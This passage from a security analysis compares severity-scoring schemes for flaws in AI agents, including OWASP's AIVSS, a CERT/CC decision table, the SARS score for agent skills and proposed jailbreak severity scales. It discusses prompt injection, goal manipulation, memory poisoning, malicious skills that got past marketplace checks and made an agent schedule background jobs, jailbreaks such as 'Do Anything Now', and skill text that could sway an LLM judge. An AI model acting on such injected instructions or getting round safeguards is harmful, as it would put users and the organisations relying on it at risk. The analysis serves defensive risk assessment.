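OWASP also chooses Active for user interaction in three examples. This is right for the deepfake, because the extorted chief executive has to take part. In the goal-manipulation example, OWASP's reason is that "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but the metric counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. OWASP gives no reason in the tool-misuse example, where the attacker talks to the agent directly.

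The table shows the effect of replacing the doubtful values, using the same scoring procedure as for Heartbleed.

| Example | OWASP's value and reason | Value that fits better | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failures | Complexity High: attacker must know the agents' internal logic | Low | 7.1 → 8.4 | 9.4 → 9.6 |
| Identity impersonation | Complexity High: a live deepfake takes skill and resources | Low | 7.4 → 8.5 | 9.3 → 9.6 |
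| Memory manipulation | Complexity High: corrupting the data unnoticed is difficult | Low | 5.8 → 6.9 | 8.9 → 9.2 |
| Tool misuse | Interaction Active: no reason given | None | 9.4 → 10.0 | 9.9 → 10.0 |
| Goal manipulation | Interaction Active: attacker must hold a conversation | None | 2.1 → 6.3 | 7.1 → 8.6 |

Some of these corrections are debatable. High complexity would be right for cascading failures if the first agent had a filter designed to stop such messages. In the goal-manipulation example, High complexity can stay because the attacker has to get past safety filters, though the skill and trial and error that OWASP also mentions shouldn't count. OWASP mentions only the attacker in its explanation of the attack on the assistant, but if the attack worked only when another person used the assistant, user interaction would be Passive and the CVSS score would be 2.3.

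The correction to goal manipulation matters most because OWASP uses that example to show that an agent's features can be the main source of risk when the technical flaw is minor. With user interaction set to None, the flaw is Medium under CVSS, and the uplift from the agent's features falls from 5.0 to 2.3. Much of the original uplift came from a CVSS score that was too low.

AIVSS makes scoring errors less visible. Correcting the scoring error for goal manipulation changes its CVSS score by 4.2 points but its AIVSS score by only 1.5. Because AIVSS compresses differences between CVSS scores, it also hides real differences in severity.

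### Version 0.5 and the Agent Payments Protocol

Version 0.5 used a different formula, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum:

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

The most detailed test of AIVSS is *Beyond the Mandate*, by Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026). In August 2026, five months after version 0.8 came out, they used version 0.5 to score threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents shop and pay on a person's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the person authorised. Signatures protect a mandate from later changes, but false or misleading information can still mislead the agent before the mandate is signed.

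The researchers identified 48 threats and scored each one separately for every type of installation it could affect. The five types included a single shopping agent, a team of agents and a marketplace. Eight threats scored High in at least one type. The table compares two of the threats under both formulas, with the researchers' factor sums unchanged. The sums might differ slightly in version 0.8, which replaced a planning factor with the natural-language factor.

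| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading information before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Reuse of a payment authorisation by one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Reuse of a payment authorisation by several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

Averaging lowers the score of any flaw whose factor sum is smaller than its CVSS score. This is a fault, because a serious technical flaw is no less serious when the agent has few risky features. Reusing a payment authorisation, for example, scored 8.9 under CVSS but was not among the eight threats rated High. Version 0.8 corrects the fault because its uplift can't be negative.

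The old formula spread scores out more. Applied to the ten examples in version 0.8, it gives one Critical score, six High and three Medium. It also responded more to differences between installations. When several agents could reuse an authorisation at once, the score rose by 0.4 points in version 0.5, compared with 0.1 in version 0.8.

Aviv and colleagues also tested whether other people would reach the same severity bands. Eight experts from universities and companies each assessed 15 of 25 threats. The experts chose the CVSS values and agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores. In 111 of 120 assessments (92.5%), the result fell in the same band as the original score.

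That is much better agreement than people usually reach with CVSS, but it helped that the experts practised on two examples and that the researchers told them which type of installation to assume. Agreement on bands can also hide disagreement about individual metrics, especially with a formula that averages scores towards the middle. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52, which would be too weak to rely on, to 0.98, which would be excellent.

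The researchers built working demonstrations that covered all eight High threats. The demonstrations show that the threats are real, but not that AIVSS ranked them correctly, because the researchers didn't run a comparable test on the lower-scoring threats. The results also provide little evidence about version 0.8, whose formula puts the same inputs in different bands.

### Comparison with expert rankings

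In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to the project to rank the ten risks. Their ranking differs considerably from the scores:

| Risk | Contributors' ranking | Position by AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Highest | Joint 3rd |
| Critical systems | Close behind the highest | 7th |
| Goal manipulation | Close behind the highest | 10th |
| Orchestration | Upper middle | 1st |
| Tool misuse | Upper middle | 2nd |
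| Memory manipulation | Upper middle | 8th |
| Supply chain | Middle | Joint 3rd |
| Identity impersonation | Middle | 6th |
| Untraceability | Lower | 9th |
| Cascading failures | Lower | 5th |

The clearest mismatch is goal manipulation, which the contributors ranked near the top and AIVSS ranks last. This is partly because the contributors ranked whole categories of risk, while each AIVSS score is for one example. OWASP's example of goal manipulation only makes an assistant inaccurate, but the contributors were worried about manipulated agents doing irreversible damage. Correcting the user interaction value would move the example up only one place.

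OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents were the project's own contributors. OWASP also reports that the risks' average scores covered only 31% of the possible range, and takes this as evidence that the risks are closely connected. But averages can also be close together when respondents disagree, because high and low rankings cancel out.

Neither OWASP nor Aviv and colleagues compared AIVSS scores with real incidents. Researchers could test the scores by repeating Allodi and Massacci's comparison of exploited and unexploited flaws, using agent flaws and AIVSS scores. VulnCheck's list of 28 exploited flaws in AI products would be a place to start, though probably only some involve agents.

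## Other proposals and the position of the standards bodies

AIVSS turns an agent's features into a score, but a team could also use those features to choose an action directly. Other proposals rate the add-ons that agents install, the jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards, and AI failures in general.

### A decision table for agents

CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft SSVC table that shares its name with OWASP's score. The draft is plainly unfinished, since its introduction consists of "AIVSS is... TODO WRITE ME". An analyst chooses one of three values for each of three inputs:

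| Input | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None: no known attacks and no public exploit | Public PoC: an exploit is public or the method is well known | Active: credible public reports of attacks |
| Agentic impact level | Copilot: heavily constrained, under human oversight, can't run code | Specialist: significant autonomy within one domain, with powerful tools | Prime mover: broad autonomy, can direct other systems and change its own logic |
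| Systemic impact | Contained: harm stays with the agent, one user's data or a non-critical system | Significant: harm to a major business function or critical internal system | Critical: a threat to the whole organisation, public safety or critical infrastructure |

The 27 combinations lead to four possible actions:

| Exploitation and systemic impact | Copilot | Specialist | Prime mover |
|---|---|---|---|
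| None, contained | Defer | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| None, significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public PoC, contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public PoC, significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Public PoC, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active, contained | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
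| Active, significant | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active, critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

Suppose attackers are already using a flaw that can harm only one user's data. The team repairs it out of cycle, ahead of routine maintenance, if the agent is a copilot, and immediately if the agent is a prime mover. Changing a copilot to a prime mover raises the priority by one level in eight of the nine rows, and in the last row the priority is already at its maximum. Autonomy therefore affects the priority but can't override the other factors. In AIVSS, by contrast, an agent's features can raise a flaw's score from 2.1 to 9.0.

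The table also separates two of OWASP's examples more sensibly than AIVSS does. The assistant that gives inaccurate answers is probably a specialist with contained impact, so its flaw would be Scheduled if a public exploit existed. The agent that cuts off a city's water is probably a prime mover with critical impact, so its flaw would be Immediate. AIVSS scores the two examples 7.1 and 9.2, respectively.

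However, only one of the table's three inputs concerns the flaw itself, and it records only whether anyone has exploited it yet. The other two describe the agent and what it can reach. A bug that leaks a file name can therefore end up in the same row as one that gives an attacker control of the whole agent. For a prime mover connected to critical systems, every flaw is Immediate, even if nobody has an exploit. CISA's table avoids this by including how much control an attacker gains and whether the attack can be automated.

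Each agent category also combines several properties. For example, an email assistant that sends messages without approval but can't run code doesn't quite fit the definition of a copilot, which requires human oversight. It may also have too few powerful tools to be a specialist. CERT/CC recommends working out the level from supporting tables instead of choosing it directly, which should help with cases like this.

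### Scores for agent skills

Skills, the add-on instructions that agents load, need fast vetting because there are so many of them. Hossain and colleagues report in their June 2026 benchmark that the OpenClaw platform hosts more than 60,000 skills and that a single campaign got 1,184 malicious ones into the platform's marketplace despite official checks.

The same group proposed a score for skills. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, describe the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), which has five dimensions, each rated from 0 to 3:

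| Dimension | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk (IFR) | No free text affects what the skill does | A user's text goes straight into the instructions |
| Data gravity (DG) | Public data only | Health records, private keys or payment details |
| Action irreversibility (AI) | Read-only | Permanent actions, such as deleting files or sending messages |
| Blast radius (BR) | Harm limited to the user | Harm to other organisations' systems |
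| Chain amplification (CA) | No more dangerous with other skills | Greatly increases what other skills can do |

SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7

Dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers' example is a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages. It scores 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, which gives 19.5 ÷ 2.7 = 7.2, or High. The skill works as described, so the score measures how dangerous it would be if someone misused it or made a mistake, not whether it contains a flaw.

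Hossain and colleagues argue that CVSS misses dangers in a skill's written instructions. They compared CVSS with SARS on 100 skills, 78 malicious and 22 harmless. The CVSS figures below are their averages, and the SARS figures come from putting their average dimension values into the SARS formula.

| Type of skill | Mean CVSS 4.0 | Mean SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 (Medium) | 6.65 (Medium) |
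| Command injection | 4.16 (Medium) | 6.34 (Medium) |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 (Medium) | 6.20 (Medium) |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 (Low) | 5.67 (Medium) |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 (Low) | 5.19 (Medium) |
| Supply chain | 2.30 (Low) | 5.09 (Medium) |
| Data exposure | 1.84 (Low) | 5.11 (Medium) |
| No issue | 0.00 | 1.67 (Low) |

The paper describes data exposure and supply chain as low under CVSS but high under SARS, yet 5.1 is only Medium on its own scale. SARS gives malicious skills higher average scores than CVSS does, but both rank the seven malicious types in nearly the same order, with only the two lowest swapped, by 0.02 points. Individual skills may differ more than these averages do.

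CVSS is sometimes stricter than SARS. The researchers' public leaderboard held 1,299 evaluations of skills on 24 May 2026. CVSS rated 164 of them High or Critical, while SARS rated 48 that high. A skill for controlling a Windows desktop scored 10.0 under CVSS and 8.0 under SARS.

Some of the low CVSS scores may come from using CVSS to rate something it wasn't designed for. CVSS rates flaws that an attacker exploits in someone else's product. With a malicious skill, the attacker wrote the product, so it's unclear what "privileges required" or "attack complexity" should mean.

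### A language model as judge

A language model assigns all the SARS values and all the CVSS values in these comparisons. The gap between the scores is therefore a gap between two sets of answers from the same model, with no independent measure of danger to show which is closer to the truth. The choice of model also matters enormously. On the labelled skills, Hossain and colleagues got these results from four judges:

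| Judge | Share flagged as vulnerable | Mean SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 5.06 |
| Llama-3.1-7B | 78% | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% | 5.57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35% | 1.74 |

Replacing Qwen with Mixtral changes the average severity from Medium to Low. Both are small, old models, and a current one would probably do much better. The researchers recommend combining several judges, which would reduce errors specific to one model but not errors the models share.

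Hossain and colleagues report that their system caught all 78 malicious skills and flagged none of the 22 harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with this table. If the 95% refers to the malicious skills, the best judge missed about four. If it refers to all 100 skills, that judge flagged at least 17 harmless ones. A different judge may have produced the reported result, but the paper also gives the system's precision as 0.96, which implies about three false alarms.

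The judge's output can also include claims that its input cannot support. It reads only a skill's files, yet its CVSS vector for the Windows skill sets exploit maturity to Attacked, with the explanation that active exploitation is confirmed. Someone who writes a malicious skill can also try to influence the judge through the skill's text, just as an attacker can influence an agent through an email.

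The June benchmark's test runs partly solve these problems, because the researchers label a skill Malicious only if the logs record harmful behaviour. One skill, for example, led the agent to schedule recurring background jobs ten times within 29 seconds. Such evidence is much better than a model's rating, but it confirms only that a skill does harm, not that a skill scoring 8 is worse than one scoring 6. Because the runs covered only flagged skills, they also can't identify harmful skills that the judge missed.

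### Severity scales for jailbreaks

In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum already treated jailbreaks much like software flaws. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists them among the "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" covered by its members' March 2025 information-sharing agreement.

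Anthropic had proposed a similar scale on 30 June, when it announced the return of its model Fable 5 after an export-control suspension, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). In its early draft, Anthropic rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), using four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
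- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the scorer adds the four values and converts the sum into a level. The scorer cannot then lower the level but may raise it, for example if the model's developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it much worse.

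Adding the values makes more sense here than in AIVSS, in principle. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each axis works that way too, adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, as with logarithms. But Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", and it gives no measurements showing that a step on one axis is equivalent to a step on another.

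A jailbreak needs its own scale mainly because the harm happens outside the AI company's systems. Suppose someone gets a model to write an exploit for a hospital's software. Nothing leaks from the AI company's servers, nobody alters its data, and the service keeps running. On a strict reading of CVSS, all six impact metrics are None and the score is 0. The hospital is harmed only if the person uses the exploit, and that damage counts toward the score for the flaw in the hospital's software.

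Jailbreak severity also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many Java programs use. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. FIRST, by contrast, wants a flaw's base score to stay the same over time.

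This means a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it. Once an open model offers the same ability, a jailbreak that unlocks it in a commercial model gives attackers little. The lower rating would be accurate for the jailbreak, but it would not mean that attackers can do less, since they have the ability either way.

Breadth has no close equivalent in CVSS either. A software flaw is in a particular product, while one piece of text can get a model to answer many unrelated requests. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that people could add to almost any forbidden question.

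The discoverability axis contradicts the CVSS assumption that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly. Anthropic gives a jailbreak 0 on this axis if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. That is a fair estimate of the current danger, but the rating can become wrong as soon as someone publishes the technique.

Someone also has to assign the rating. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but "contest severity" and decide for themselves how soon to update their safeguards. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level limits this only if someone outside the company agrees with the values on the four axes. Anthropic's draft gives hypothetical and historical examples of the scale, but it does not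 test whether different people would reach the same rating.

Neither scale would help much with prompt injection, where the attacker tricks an agent that is working for somebody else. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model. Jailbreak ratings are more relevant when the agent is the attacker, because a reliable way around filters like those that stopped GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym could give many more people access to the model's skill.

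### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite score for AI failures in general, including biased decisions and models that get worse as their data changes. It sorts more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. The score is likelihood multiplied by impact, adjusted for context, regulation, technical exposure, the deployment and any risk that remains after safeguards. The method then uses simulation to show how much the score might vary.

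The incidents are a better starting point than a list of imagined threats. But they show only what has gone wrong, not how much weight each adjustment deserves, and the simulation can't correct a bad input estimate. A single number that mixes legal exposure with technical exposure may suit an auditor comparing whole systems. It is less useful to a security team, because a system that needs a patch could get the same score as one that needs paperwork.

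### NIST and FIRST

*NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that NIST decided to score fewer flaws after CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's August request for comments on modernising the NVD covers seven areas, according to MeriTalk, and was open until 13 October.

NIST asks whether current severity scoring systems, vulnerability identifiers and product names are "sufficient for an AI-driven environment", in the words of ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). TechInformed reports that NIST also asks which tasks AI can take over, which ones people should still review, and how AI might help set priorities. These questions don't commit NIST to adopting a new score or keeping the old ones.

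Much of the request is about using AI to process vulnerability records, which is different from scoring flaws in AI agents. Even perfect automated CVSS scoring would require a decision on whether an email assistant counts as a user.

*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post on the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io, urged people who report flaws or build products on CVE data to reply to NIST. Their answers matter because a change to the NVD affects everyone who uses its data, including people who don't follow debates about CVSS.

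Only FIRST, which owns CVSS, can change what the metrics mean, for example by letting an agent count as a user. But NIST can choose what to publish beside a CVSS score. If someone else supplied a score for agents, NIST could publish it there, as it did with CISA's SSVC answers.

The extra work might be manageable. Google's count of flaws in AI software suggests a total of about 2,250 for 2026, roughly a twentieth of the CVEs that NIST processed in 2025. The harder problem is that an agent's tools and autonomy vary between installations, so a public database could publish a score only for an assumed setup.

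### A separate score or better guidance?

The proposals differ in what they rate, and the evidence for all of them is thin:

| Proposal | What it rates | Output | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | A flaw together with the agent's features | 0 to 10 | Eight experts mostly agreed on severity bands, using version 0.5 |
| Draft SSVC table for agents | The agent's autonomy and reach, and known exploitation | One of four actions | None in the draft |
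| SARS | A skill | 0 to 10 | 100 labelled skills, scored by language models |
| Anthropic's jailbreak scale | A technique for getting past safeguards | One of five levels | Worked examples |
| CORTEX | A failure of any AI system | Composite score | Groups drawn from over 1,200 incidents |

The case for a separate score is strongest for jailbreaks, because CVSS measures the wrong harm and its assumptions leave out two of the most important factors. Guidance on the existing metrics would not fix these problems.

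The main argument for scoring flaws in agents separately is that CVSS leaves out important features. Hossain and colleagues point out that it has no metric for how easily text can redirect an agent, or for how much more dangerous a skill becomes when combined with others. A separate score could include these features, and its maintainers could revise it as agents change without affecting the CVSS scores of ordinary software.

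A feature that CVSS omits matters only if including it would change what a team fixes first. SARS ranks types of malicious skill in almost the same order as CVSS. AIVSS changes the order of OWASP's examples, but some of the differences came from mistakes in the CVSS vectors.

Better guidance would address those mistakes directly. FIRST could also settle many disagreements like those over EchoLeak and the first Cursor flaw by publishing a few worked examples. Scorers would have the same disagreements under a new score built on CVSS, and a score that replaced CVSS would need its own guidance.

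People may not read guidance, and 30% of the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues had never done so. But the experts who tested AIVSS agreed well with one another, which suggests that practice and a stated setup help scorers agree, though the study had no untrained group for comparison.

Researchers could run a fairer test with little effort by giving two groups of scorers the same 50 agent flaws. One group would use CVSS with a page of worked examples about agents, and the other would use AIVSS. Agreement within each group would show which method people apply more consistently. It wouldn't show which ranking is more useful, and finding that out would be slow because few attacks on agents have been detected.
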